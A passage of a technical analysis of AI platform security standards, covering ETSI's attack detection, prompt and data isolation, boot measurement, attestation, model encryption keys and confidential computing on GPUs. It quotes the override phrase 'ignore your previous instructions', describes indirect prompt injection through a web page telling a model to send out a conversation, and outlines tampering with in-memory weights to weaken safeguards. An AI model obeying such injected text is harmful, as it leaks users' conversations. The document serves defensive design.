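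The case against detecting attacks at the platform level is strongest for attacks that depend on meaning. The sentence "ignore your previous instructions" is suspicious in a bank's chatbot but ordinary in a tool for editing articles about computer security. A detector that serves both can't distinguish the two cases unless the application supplies the context. Detection also conflicts with confidentiality, because it requires reading the query. If a tenant uses confidential computing to hide its queries from the operator, the operator's detector can't examine them. The tenant could run the detector inside its own trusted execution environment, but would then have to supply the computing power and verify the detector's code.

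ETSI also sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate for the detector. Its 2023 report cites four academic papers as examples of detection methods, but they date from 2019 to 2021, before chatbots came into wide use, and one concerns audiovisual speech recognition. The 2026 specification refers readers to that report for the mechanism and its deployment, and adds no newer studies. Neither document therefore gives a buyer much reason to expect that a conforming detector will recognise a prompt injection against a current language model.

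Because hostile queries are usually rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of a million queries are hostile, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will catch 95 attacks and flag about 10,000 innocent queries, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms will be real. A detector placed in line would refuse those innocent queries. One running alongside would send the application provider 10,000 false warnings, and staff who receive that many tend to stop reading them. A buyer should ask a supplier for real figures, measured on traffic like the buyer's own and against attackers who know about the detector.

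ETSI recommends checking the model's results for sensitive data but doesn't describe how to do it. Its description of the detection engine covers only queries and the samples in them. To check an answer before releasing it, the gateway would have to call the engine again, which would add a second delay.

On balance, a platform should offer an attack detector but not take responsibility for the outcome. The detector is most useful against attacks with a measurable pattern, such as mass querying or inputs that need unusually large amounts of computation. For attacks hidden in the meaning of a text, the application provider has to decide how the system should respond and should assume that some attacks will get through.

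### Separating instructions from data

ETSI's clause on accelerator isolation also covers part of the application's job. It recommends that the service isolate prompts, data and reasoning to prevent injection attacks by malicious users. ETSI added this recommendation in March 2026. According to a note, suppliers can do this in software, with separate processes or modules, or in hardware, with a separate channel for each kind of content.

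In ordinary computing, keeping instructions apart from data makes many attacks harder. A language model is difficult to protect in this way because it normally receives everything as one sequence of text. For example, an application that summarises a web page sends the model the developer's instructions, the user's request and the page together. The platform could carry each of these through its own hardware channel, but they would still be combined at the model's input, so the model might still follow an instruction in the page such as "send this conversation to the following address".

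Separate channels could still help, but the application would have to label the web page as untrusted, the platform would have to preserve that label, and the developer would have to train the model not to take instructions from text that carries it. Even then the model might follow such instructions, so the protection would depend on training that the platform operator doesn't control. An application provider can protect the conversation more reliably by removing the tools the model could misuse while it reads untrusted text. For example, removing the model's ability to send messages prevents it from sending the conversation to anyone.

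The recommendation is also worded too narrowly. It refers to malicious users, but in the web-page example the user is the victim and the attacker is whoever wrote the page. ETSI lists this attack, indirect prompt injection, among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software, although no provision in EN 304 223 names it. Isolation helps more clearly when a fault or a hostile process mixes one user's prompt with another's data, which is an access problem that the platform can solve.

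### When the platform changes the model

Safeguards in a model or application, in turn, work only if the platform runs them faithfully. In October 2026, NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium demonstrated how compromised infrastructure could affect a model and its reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it (Garland, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, Eclypsium website, 2026).

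*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) summarised a report by Eclypsium. An attacker may be able to change a running model's weights by tampering with any of the layers it depends on, such as software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and other devices. The easiest target is the host, which includes the operating system and graphics drivers. The change can be small. For example, a model that writes software might become more likely to choose an unsafe component or to weaken the check that confirms a website's identity. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) described the risk for chatbots as bypassed safeguards and misinformation.

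Eclypsium has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a product that checks hardware in AI data centres, including NVIDIA's accelerators, servers and their management controllers. That doesn't make the demonstration wrong. ETSI had already listed changes to a model in memory as a threat in 2023, and the demonstration makes that threat more concrete. But a test by someone with nothing to sell would be better evidence of how easily an attacker could make such changes in a well-run data centre.

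Such an attack would get past several of the protections in both standards. Checking the model file before inference would miss it if the attacker changes only the copy in memory, because the file on disk remains intact. Security tests before deployment would also miss a change made later. A developer who investigates a complaint by running the same file on a clean machine would see normal behaviour and might dismiss the complaint.

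ETSI recommends monitoring a system's performance over time, which could reveal a broad change in behaviour but is much less likely to reveal one that affects only one kind of answer. An application provider also cannot rely on a filter that checks the model's answers if the filter runs on the same host, because an attacker who controls the host can alter the filter too.

The application provider can partly protect itself by running the filter on a separate machine and repeating its tests on the servers that answer users. But only the platform can produce the evidence about firmware and system software that the provider needs to rule out tampering below the model.

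## How does a platform show that it started with the right software?

A server can use two start-up procedures to guard against altered firmware and system software. Secure boot stops the server if a piece of software fails its check. Measured boot records a cryptographic fingerprint of each piece and lets start-up continue whatever the fingerprint is. Attestation then delivers the signed record to someone outside the machine.

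ETSI's 2026 specification requires secure boot but not attestation, which appears in its requirements clauses only in an example. A conforming server could therefore refuse to start with altered firmware yet give its tenants no way to check what it started with.

### Secure boot

Secure boot begins with code that the manufacturer permanently fixed in the chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, sets out what this code has to check. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025). Chip makers can build the design into processors, accelerators and disks.

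When Caliptra receives its own firmware, the fixed code first hashes the vendor's list of public keys and checks that the result matches a hash in the chip's fuses, which hold data that nobody can rewrite. It confirms that the vendor's key has not been revoked, then verifies two signatures on the firmware, one from the vendor and one from the machine's owner. Next it checks that the firmware's hash matches the signed value. Finally, it rejects the firmware if its security version number is lower than a counter in the fuses.

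The owner's signature protects against a stolen vendor signing key only if the chip's fuses also hold a hash of the owner's keys. Otherwise, Caliptra accepts whatever owner key arrives with the firmware. Attestation would reveal a substituted owner key, because Caliptra includes the owner key in its report.

A successful secure boot shows that the holders of accepted keys signed each piece of software and that nobody altered it afterwards. A vendor can sign firmware that contains a serious flaw, so a successful boot doesn't support the conclusion in ETSI's *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023) that every component "will operate as expected". Secure boot also cannot detect a change that an attacker makes in memory after the check.

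The mandatory clause in the 2026 specification requires "a secure boot mechanism" but does not list the components to check or mention accelerators, so a supplier could argue that checking the host's software is enough.

### Measured boot

A server doing measured boot keeps the fingerprints in a special register. Software cannot write a chosen value to this register. It can only extend it, using this rule:

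new value = hash(old value joined to the hash of the next component)

Caliptra's registers hold 384 bits, too many for an example on paper. Suppose instead that every fingerprint has two digits and that the hash function joins two fingerprints into a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00. The table compares a normal start with one in which an attacker has altered the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system.

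| Component | Normal fingerprint | Normal calculation | Register | Calculation with altered boot loader | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 0012 ÷ 97, remainder 12 | 12 | 0012 ÷ 97, remainder 12 | 12 |
| Boot loader | 34 | 1234 ÷ 97, remainder 70 | 70 | 1235 ÷ 97, remainder 71 | 71 |
| Operating system | 56 | 7056 ÷ 97, remainder 72 | 72 | 7156 ÷ 97, remainder 75 | 75 |

The alteration changes the boot loader's fingerprint from 34 to 35 and the final value from 72 to 75, although the firmware and operating system are unchanged. The final value also depends on the order in which the server records the components. If it recorded the operating system before the boot loader, the three normal components would give 19 instead of 72.

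With this toy function, an attacker could hide the altered boot loader by also supplying an operating system with the fingerprint 53, which brings the final value back to 72. Real hash functions prevent this because nobody knows a practical way to find a component that produces a chosen result.

Each component measures the next one before starting it, so an altered boot loader's fingerprint is in the register before the boot loader runs. The boot loader could still record a false fingerprint for the operating system, but it cannot remove its own. A verifier that finds a bad component therefore has no reason to believe the measurements that component made.

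The server also keeps a log of the fingerprints, because the final value doesn't show which component changed. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log and checks that the result matches the value in the register. The log doesn't need separate protection, because an edited log would give a different result.

Data-centre operators often update firmware without restarting the machine, so the current version doesn't show which versions ran earlier. Suppose one device moves from version A to C, while another moves from A to B and then to C. Both now run C, but if B had a flaw, an attacker may have used it to tamper with the second device. CHIPS Alliance handles this with two registers, one for the current firmware and one for every version since the last full restart. A verifier can replay the log against the second register to find out whether B ran in that time.

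Measured boot doesn't stop bad software from running, and it helps only if someone examines the result. A matching measurement shows only that the software was as expected when the machine loaded it. This falls well short of ETSI's 2022 definition of platform integrity, which requires "complete assurance" of a correct and reliable system "under all conditions".

### A root of trust for each accelerator

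An accelerator has its own processor, memory and firmware. In ETSI's framework, the host and every accelerator therefore each have a boot module, which holds the fixed code that runs first, and a root of trust, which stores and reports the measurements. A server with eight accelerators has nine separate chains of measurements.

ETSI gives only a brief reason for not having the host measure the accelerators, which is that each accelerator can then start from its own trust anchor. A stronger reason is security, because an attacker who controlled the host could falsely report that the accelerators were all in order. An accelerator that signs its own report can still send it through the host's software, since the host can block the report but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.

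The host and the accelerator produce separate reports, and two good reports do not prove that both are in the same server. An attacker could combine a genuine report from one machine with a report from another. The host itself therefore needs to check the accelerator's report and set up a protected connection to that same accelerator.

A root of trust inside the accelerator also depends on the rest of the chip for some of its information. In Caliptra's passive mode, the surrounding chip measures its own firmware and sends the results to Caliptra, which stores and signs them. CHIPS Alliance lists false measurements from the surrounding chip as a threat but leaves the entry for countermeasures blank. Caliptra's signature therefore proves which measurements it received, but the chip maker has to make sure that they were accurate.

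### Following the evidence

A tenant who wants to check a rented accelerator can use remote attestation. A developer on NVIDIA's forum described the procedure for the company's Hopper GPUs in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* It works as follows:

1. The tenant's software generates a nonce, a random number for one use only, and sends it to the GPU's driver on the host.
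2. The driver asks a small processor inside the GPU for signed measurements.
3. The verifier obtains the GPU's certificate, traces it back to NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked it.
4. The verifier uses the certificate to check the signature on the report. It also confirms that the report contains the nonce, so that an attacker cannot reuse a report from before a break-in.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, the fingerprints that genuine software should produce.
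6. The tenant decides whether to trust the GPU, for example before releasing a decryption key.

The GPU produces its report using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol through which a device identifies itself and reports its measurements. Because SPDM works across manufacturers, a server can request this information from a network card or a disk in the same way as from a GPU. SPDM carries the evidence but doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. In chips that include it, Caliptra can sign the SPDM messages.

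Caliptra's signing keys depend on the firmware. They come from a scheme called the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which wolfSSL's *Caliptra* describes as a layered identity. Each chip has a secret from the factory. At each stage of start-up, the running code mixes its secret with the hash of the next component to make a new secret, and derives a signing key from it. It passes the new secret and key to the next component but withholds its own. If an attacker alters the next component, that component receives a different key and cannot sign as the genuine one. Each stage also issues a certificate for the next key, so a verifier can follow the certificates from the manufacturer to the running firmware.

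Anyone who copied the factory secret before delivery could impersonate the chip. The CHIPS Alliance design lets the owner burn fresh random data into the chip on arrival, which changes the keys derived from then on. The owner has to record the new identity over a connection that an attacker can't intercept. Even then, someone with physical access to the machine may be able to extract secrets and forge reports.

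NVIDIA offers a cloud service that acts as the verifier for GPUs and returns its findings in a signed token. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the token records whether the measurements and nonce matched, along with the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware. The tenant still has to decide which findings are acceptable. For instance, a policy that checks only for matching measurements could accept an old driver, because the driver's measurements match the reference values for its version.

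Much of a GPU driver runs on the host, outside the chip that signs the attestation report, so a verifier can't tell from the label "driver" alone how much of the driver the GPU has measured. A tenant should find out what each measurement covers before relying on it, and should attest the host separately.

Intel describes a combined check in which its own service verifies the host and NVIDIA's verifies the GPU. Intel calls the two verifiers independent, but because each checks a different part of the machine, Intel's service won't necessarily catch the mistake if NVIDIA's wrongly approves a GPU.

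### Missing reference values

Even if a verifier confirms that a measurement is recent and properly signed, it may have no reference value to compare it with. According to an IETF page, NVIDIA runs a public service that provides reference values for GPU drivers, GPU start-up firmware, network cards and switches. For network devices, NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* names four product families, ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3. The format follows a draft standard and may still change.

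A server also contains a main board, disks and other parts, often from several suppliers. If a supplier doesn't publish reference values, the operator can record measurements from a machine it believes to be clean and use those instead. This detects later changes but misses malicious firmware that was already there on delivery. The operator also has to repeat the measurements after every update, and its tenants have to trust the result. Tenants also have to trust the operator when it builds its own version of the operating system, because only the operator can publish reference values for it.

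Buyers can reduce the problem by requiring suppliers to issue signed reference values with every firmware release, as NVIDIA does for its ConnectX cards. Operators should issue them for their own software too.

Even with published values, the check still depends on the supplier. NVIDIA makes the GPU, certifies its identity, publishes the reference values and runs the verification service. It labels this arrangement "Most Secure" in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The arrangement is convenient, and a separate service is harder for a dishonest platform operator to manipulate. But it provides no independent check if an attacker gets into NVIDIA's own systems.

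A tenant can instead run NVIDIA's verification software locally, which removes the need to trust the cloud service's result but still relies on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values. NVIDIA also collects IP addresses and the unique identities of GPUs when it provides attestation, which reduces privacy.

### Genuine firmware with known flaws

Even complete reference values don't help if the approved firmware is vulnerable. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3023, February 2026* (2026) warned of flaws in AMD server processor platforms that affected the start-up firmware of four Supermicro product generations. Some of the flaws concerned the technology that AMD uses to protect virtual machines from the operator. An unpatched server could still pass secure boot because its firmware came from the proper supplier, and its measurements would match the reference values for that version.

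An attacker could undo the fix by reinstalling the old version, which still has a valid signature. Caliptra's version counter prevents this. If the flawed firmware has security version 5 and the repaired firmware has version 6, the chip permanently rejects version 5 once the counter in the fuses reaches 6.

However, the operator cannot go back if version 6 turns out to be unstable. The fuses also hold a limited number of steps, at least 64, and CHIPS Alliance expects vendors to use them sparingly. A vendor can disable the counter if it manages old versions in another way.

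A verifier can react faster by rejecting any machine whose software is below a minimum version. This needs no permanent change to the chip, and a tenant can apply it on the day a fix appears. But it protects only tenants who check, so the two methods work best together. If no fix exists yet, the tenant can only accept the risk or move sensitive work elsewhere.

### The controller that repairs the server

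The safe mode that ETSI recommends runs on a "minimal system", which holds just enough code for recovery. ETSI suggests using the baseboard management controller for this, with a recovery function in the operator's management software. The controller is practical for this because it can work when the main operating system cannot.

That independence also makes the controller dangerous. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* notes that the controller's firmware runs outside the operating system's control and has full access to the server's resources. An attacker who takes over the controller can therefore interfere with the recovery meant to remove them.

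In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC controller software that was given the maximum severity score of 10. The Stack reported that a remote attacker could create an administrator account with a simple request and no password, and that the affected server brands included Asus, HPE, Gigabyte and Lenovo. On 25 June, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that attackers were using the flaw. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, this was the first controller vulnerability in the agency's catalogue of exploited flaws. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records that federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the fix or another approved measure, or stop using the product.

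A root of trust in the controller helps, but Supermicro's experience shows that it is hard to get right. In January 2025, the company fixed a flaw that let attackers install malicious controller firmware. Researchers at the security company Binarly then found a way around the fix, and they found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, that also bypassed the controller's root of trust (Ivanov, 2025). Supermicro's repair for that flaw was incomplete too, and *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) described a third round of problems.

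Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* warns that malicious firmware could survive restarts of the controller and give the attacker access to the host. These flaws are harder to exploit than the one in MegaRAC, because the attacker must either get an administrator to install the firmware or already have access similar to an administrator's. In September 2025, the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) listed no known exploitation of one of them, CVE-2025-7937.

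AI data centre operators are finding such flaws in their own equipment. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes one, discovered by a security team at the AI cloud company CoreWeave, that could let an attacker with administrator rights on a controller compromise it permanently.

Many operators still leave controllers open to attack. Network World's *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (2026) reported in July that researchers had found more than 36,000 vulnerable controllers on the public internet. Aviatrix, a network security company, says 24,650 of them reveal password hashes before login. An attacker can copy a hash and try to guess the password offline. The weakness is part of the IPMI 2.0 management protocol, so operators need to use long passwords and either disable the protocol or keep it off networks attackers can reach.

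ETSI's design does not address this risk, because it gives the host and each accelerator a boot module and a root of trust but gives the minimal system neither. The component that repairs the rest of the platform could therefore go unmeasured. A safer platform would also verify and attest the controller's firmware and, as ETSI recommended in 2023, put the controller on a separate management network.

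Checking firmware signatures on the chip would also limit how much the recovery process has to trust the management controller. In Caliptra's newer subsystem mode, the controller can deliver firmware to a chip during start-up, but Caliptra checks the signatures before running it. A compromised controller could withhold the firmware and keep the server offline, but it could not make the chip accept unsigned code or, if the version counter is in use, an old, vulnerable version.

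## How are models and data protected in storage and in transit?

Start-up checks cannot protect a model file after someone has copied it off the server. ETSI's 2026 specification addresses this risk by requiring platforms to keep models and datasets confidential in storage and in transit. It recommends, but does not require, tenant-managed keys, decryption tied to one accelerator, and integrity checks before use.

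The mandatory requirement does not specify a method, algorithm or minimum key length for protecting stored files, although ETSI's informative annexes assume encryption throughout. The requirement also covers only models and datasets. A supplier could therefore leave stored scripts unencrypted and still conform, even though ETSI's threat analysis includes theft of a training script and a separate clause protects AI data sent to or from the platform.

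### Encrypting connections and files

A platform can encrypt the connection, the file or both. For connections, ETSI gives TLS 1.3 as an example, the protocol behind secure websites. TLS often checks only the server's identity, so a platform also needs to check who is connecting to it. Otherwise it could send a model to an impostor over an encrypted connection.

TLS protects data only in transit, so a model sent over TLS to a container registry is readable there unless something else encrypts it. If the developer encrypts the model file before sending it, the file stays unreadable on the network, in the registry and on the disk of the server that downloads it. ETSI's design therefore relies mainly on file encryption for models and uses TLS to protect the keys as they travel between machines.

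Models and datasets need protection even when they move between servers inside a cluster, because the duty to protect them in transit isn't limited to data entering or leaving the platform. The clause on connections covers data sent "to and from the platform", and a platform can be a whole cluster, so a supplier might argue that this clause doesn't apply to traffic between its own servers.

Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from replacing a model with a different one. A signature can reveal the replacement, but it must cover every file, because a model usually consists of several and an attacker might change only one. In the model signing format from OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, the publisher lists the hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process), and signs the list. Verification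 then fails if any file has changed. The platform must already know which publisher's key to expect, because an attacker could otherwise sign a forged model with their own key.

### Three levels of keys

In its 2023 report, ETSI recommends three levels of keys for the encryption service. Each model or dataset has its own asset key, which encrypts the file. Each tenant has a tenant key, which encrypts that tenant's asset keys. The platform's hardware unique key, a secret that the manufacturer fixes in one device, encrypts the tenant keys. Tenant keys stay in the security management module on a separate server, and only asset keys travel to the machine that runs the model.

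Suppose tenant A stores models A1 and A2, and tenant B stores B1 and B2. The platform then has seven keys: one hardware unique key, two tenant keys and four asset keys. The table covers the case where a thief has copied every encrypted file and every encrypted key from the platform's disks.

| What the thief also obtains | Models the thief can read | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | The hardware unique key is not on the disks |
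| The asset key for A1 | A1 | It decrypts one file and no other keys |
| Tenant A's key | A1 and A2 | It decrypts both of A's asset keys |
| The hardware unique key | All four | It decrypts both tenant keys, which decrypt all the asset keys |
| Control of tenant A's application | A1 and A2 | The service decrypts A's models for the application automatically |

In the last case, the thief does not need to steal a key. Automatic decryption saves developers from rewriting their applications, but it also decrypts data for an attacker who has taken over one of those applications.

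The leak or loss of a hardware unique key is also the hardest to recover from. ETSI recommends that nobody be able to change the key after the factory sets it, so an operator whose key has leaked has to replace the hardware. If the chip fails, every tenant key that depends on the hardware key becomes unreadable. Tenants therefore need a protected copy of their models or keys somewhere else.

Separate tenant keys protect tenants from each other, but not necessarily from the operator, who runs the server that holds the keys. ETSI suggests, but does not require, using tenant and asset keys only inside a trusted execution environment. Without this restriction, a dishonest administrator may be able to use a tenant's key even though the tenant manages it through a web portal.

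### Replacing or deleting a tenant key

With three levels of keys, replacing a tenant key takes little computation. If A1 and A2 are each one terabyte and each asset key is 32 bytes, the platform re-encrypts only 64 bytes of keys instead of two terabytes of models. It can then destroy the old tenant key. A thief who steals the old key later cannot use it to decrypt the re-encrypted asset keys.

Replacing the tenant key does not help if the thief has already copied the old encrypted asset keys, because the old tenant key still decrypts those copies and the asset keys themselves have not changed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns customers of its key management service that replacing an upper key does not re-encrypt any data and cannot repair the damage from a compromised data key.

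AWS advises against routine key replacement unless a regulation or company rule requires it. Because its service keeps all old key versions so that customers can still read old data, replacement adds no security. But replacement does add some security on a platform that re-encrypts its asset keys and destroys the old tenant key.

If the asset key for A1 leaks, the platform has to create a new one and re-encrypt the whole terabyte. Re-encryption protects only the copy on the platform, so a thief who has both the old file and the old key can still read that version of the model.

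Deleting tenant A's key makes it impossible to decrypt the asset keys for A1 and A2, so every encrypted copy of both models becomes unreadable, including copies in backups and on discarded disks. This technique, called cryptographic erase, is a good defence against incomplete erasure, one of the threats in ETSI's analysis. In its latest guidance on erasing storage media, NIST (2025) expanded the types of keys that organisations may use for cryptographic erase and clarified when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable. ETSI's tenant keys would normally be managed outside the device.

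The deletion has to include every copy of the tenant key. If a backup still contains the encrypted tenant key, the hardware unique key can decrypt it and make both models readable again. A running server may also hold an asset key or a decrypted model in memory. Deleting the wrong tenant's key is just as serious a mistake, since it could destroy all of that tenant's models at once.

### Tying a model to one accelerator

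Device-bound decryption is for models that leave the data centre for an edge server. ETSI's 2023 procedure first ties a key to an accelerator and later uses it to load the model:

1. An administrator asks the security management module to create a key for a particular tenant and accelerator.
2. The module sends the new key over a protected connection to the accelerator's trusted execution environment.
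3. The accelerator encrypts the key with its own hardware unique key and stores the result.
4. The edge server downloads a container image with the encrypted model and starts the container.
5. When the application loads the model, an encryption module in the container asks the accelerator for the tenant's key.
6. The accelerator decrypts the key and sends it to the encryption module.
7. The encryption module decrypts the model and passes it to the application.

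In step 7 the host decrypts the model, which contradicts ETSI's conclusion that only the chosen accelerator can do so. The accelerator protects the key in storage but then passes it to the host. An administrator of the edge server, or malicious software with the same rights, could copy the key or the decrypted model from the host's memory. The copied key would also decrypt every other copy of the same container image, on any machine.

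Device-bound decryption still protects the model if someone copies the image or steals only the disk. It is much weaker if a thief takes the whole server, a realistic risk at an unattended site, because the thief then has the accelerator too. ETSI intends the accelerator to respond only to the encryption module on its own host, but the procedure has no step where the accelerator checks the host's software before releasing the key.

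ETSI kept this procedure in 2026, and its new annexes only refer to it. The same annexes describe joined host and accelerator enclaves that even the operating system's root administrator cannot enter. Running the encryption module and the application inside these enclaves would keep the key and the model out of ordinary memory. Device-bound decryption needs this combination to work as intended, but ETSI does not tell designers to combine the two mechanisms.

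Alternatively, the accelerator could decrypt the model itself, so that the key never leaves the chip. That would make ETSI's conclusion true, but suppliers would first have to change their AI software, which often reads and rearranges a model's weights on the host before sending them to the accelerator.

### Releasing keys only to attested hardware

A key service can withhold the key until the whole machine, including the host and the accelerator, passes attestation. NVIDIA designed such a system for companies that want to run someone else's model on their own machines. AI companies usually protect their models by offering them only through a cloud service, but many business customers want to keep their data in an environment they control.

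NVIDIA's design uses a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read. In the *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider builds and signs the virtual machine's image, encrypts the model, and gives a key management service the key and the conditions for releasing it. Once the operator starts the virtual machine, the machine collects evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own software. A verifier checks this evidence, and the key service confirms the requester's identity. The service sends the key into the virtual machine only after both checks succeed. The virtual machine then decrypts the model in protected memory and starts accepting queries.

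This avoids the weakness in ETSI's procedure, because the key never passes through ordinary host memory. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* also bars keys from any storage the host can read and requires the system to withhold the key whenever a check fails. Because a routine firmware update changes the measurements, the second rule may keep the model offline after a restart until the new version is on the approved list.

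NVIDIA says the model provider controls the keys, but the flow places them in an "on-prem" key management service. If the customer runs that service, the provider must ensure that the customer's administrators cannot copy the keys from it. Otherwise, the administrators could decrypt the model without attestation.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for key-release conditions. A manifest identifies a model's weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a machine must present to receive the key. The model's builder and the custodian that runs the key-release service, or key broker, both sign the manifest.

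In the check that Pogorelec (2026) describes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, software that needs to run the model first requests a single-use challenge from the broker. It then sends attestation evidence that covers the challenge, a measurement of the software and a temporary public key. If the evidence passes, the broker encrypts the model key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. An attacker who forwards genuine evidence from an approved machine therefore receives a key they cannot use.

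The broker must also decide in advance which manifest it trusts. Otherwise, an attacker could write a manifest that approves a malicious program and sign it with their own keys. As OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explained in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, valid signatures do not give a policy authority if the requester supplied the policy.

Permission to use the model expires unless the software renews it on schedule. If renewal fails, the software must stop answering queries and wipe the key from memory. A builder can use this to withdraw access when a contract ends or when someone finds a flaw in an approved version. ETSI's 2023 report recommended a similar facility, which would let a tenant allow a third party to decrypt an asset for a limited time, but the 2026 requirements leave it out. Renewal makes the customer depend on the broker. An edge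 site that loses its connection for longer than the renewal period would have to stop using the model, even if nothing is wrong with its server.

There is still little public evidence for the manifest. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE reported running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers. But the public demonstration uses synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key, and it runs the broker and the model's software in one ordinary program. All 91 public tests pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU.

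Siddique ran the demonstration with an approved measurement and then with a changed one, and the broker released the key only for the approved one. This shows that the release rule works as written, but not that a real server would keep the key secret, so a builder still needs to test the system on the machines it plans to use.

Even on real hardware, the broker can check only the evidence it receives. According to the Agentic AI Foundation article, an approved program with a function for exporting the weights can still export them after passing verification. The broker would also accept evidence forged with a chip's stolen signing key and release the model key to an unprotected machine.

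## How are models and data protected while they are being processed?

Once a server has decrypted a model, the model's secrecy depends on how the platform protects it during processing. ETSI requires secure and isolated environments for processing, but only recommends protecting the connection between the host's processor and the accelerator. A supplier can follow this recommendation by encrypting the connection, isolating it or both.

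Making protection of the connection to the accelerator optional weakens the mandatory rule, because the model and the queries have to cross that connection. A supplier could isolate the host's memory well and still send both to the accelerator unprotected.

Isolation keeps other software on the server away from the data, for example by flagging each transfer with the environment it belongs to. Only encryption protects the data from someone who attaches a probe to the wires, because a flag doesn't stop the probe from reading it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe such probes for PCIe, called analysers, as common in the industry for debugging new chips. PCIe is the usual connection between a processor and a GPU.

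### Joining the host and the accelerator

The confidential computing procedure in ETSI's informative annexes can protect both the environments and the connection. It has nine steps:

1. An administrator asks the platform's security management module for a new confidential environment.
2. The module checks, for example, that enough capacity is free and that the administrator has permission, then starts the work.
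3. A security function in the host's enclave measures the host side and sets up an environment there.
4. The host's security function asks its counterpart in the accelerator to set up the other half.
5. The accelerator measures its own resources and sets up its environment.
6. The accelerator sends its measurements to the host.
7. The host verifies them through attestation.
8. If the original request asked for encryption, the two sides agree on a shared key.
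9. The host tells the security management module that the environment is ready.

The application then runs in the host's half and sends data to the accelerator's half for computation. According to ETSI, only the owner of the joint environment can use it. The hardware blocks other tenants, the operating system's root administrator and the administrator of the hypervisor, which is the software that runs the server's virtual machines.

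The eighth step is optional, and whoever makes the request in the first step decides whether it happens. If that is an administrator working for the platform operator, then someone the design is supposed to shut out can leave the connection unencrypted. A tenant should therefore make the request through its own software, which the annexes allow, or check the setting before sending any data.

The procedure also gives the tenant no evidence, because the result of the host's check on the accelerator goes to the security management module, which the operator may run. A tenant that distrusts the operator has to do its own attestation of the host and the accelerator before it releases a key.

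ETSI suggests Diffie-Hellman key exchange for agreeing on the shared key. This method lets two parties create a secret over a line that others can read, but by itself it doesn't prove who is at the other end. Malicious software between the host and the accelerator could agree on a separate key with each and read everything that passes. Designers therefore need to tie the exchange to the identity that the accelerator proved during attestation, but ETSI's procedure doesn't specify this step.

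### How NVIDIA builds it

NVIDIA's confidential mode follows a similar sequence but always encrypts the connection. A GPU can join a confidential virtual machine only if the host's processor has its own memory protection, either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP. The GPU driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware first agree on a session key. Attestation comes next, and programs can run on the GPU only after it succeeds. When the tenant finishes, the platform clears the GPU before shutting down the virtual machine.

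The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's protected memory directly. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU then copies it into its own protected memory and decrypts it. The operator can read the bounce buffer but sees only encrypted data.

Each message also carries an authentication tag, a value that no longer matches if someone changes the message. Both sides count the messages and use the count in the encryption. If an attacker records a valid message and sends it again later, decryption fails because the receiver's count has increased.

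The confidential mode also blocks several indirect routes to tenant data. The baseboard management controller, which attackers have repeatedly taken over, can still monitor the GPU's health but cannot access tenant data. The GPU disables its JTAG debugging port and the performance counters that developers use to find slow code, because the counters could reveal what a tenant is computing. NVIDIA offers a development mode that turns the counters back on, so a tenant with real data should check that the GPU isn't in that mode.

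A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange partial results over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. The older Hopper generation left this traffic unencrypted in its eight-GPU confidential mode. The Blackwell generation encrypts it for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. The newest generation, Rubin, extends protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

ETSI's recommendation covers only the connection between processor and accelerator. A Hopper server could therefore follow it fully even if its GPUs exchanged unencrypted data.

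Confidential computing doesn't stop the operator from making a model unavailable. NVIDIA says the version that protects containers also doesn't cover application flaws, or networks and storage outside the enclave.

### Apple's service in Google's data centres

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a large service built on these ideas, handles AI requests that are too demanding for the models on Apple's devices. When Apple introduced it in 2024, it ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the work would run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

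Apple kept its five requirements for the service:

- the servers keep no user data after answering a request;
- technology enforces the privacy guarantees, so they don't depend on a promise;
- nobody has privileged access to a running server;
- an attacker cannot single out a particular user;
- outside researchers can verify all of this.

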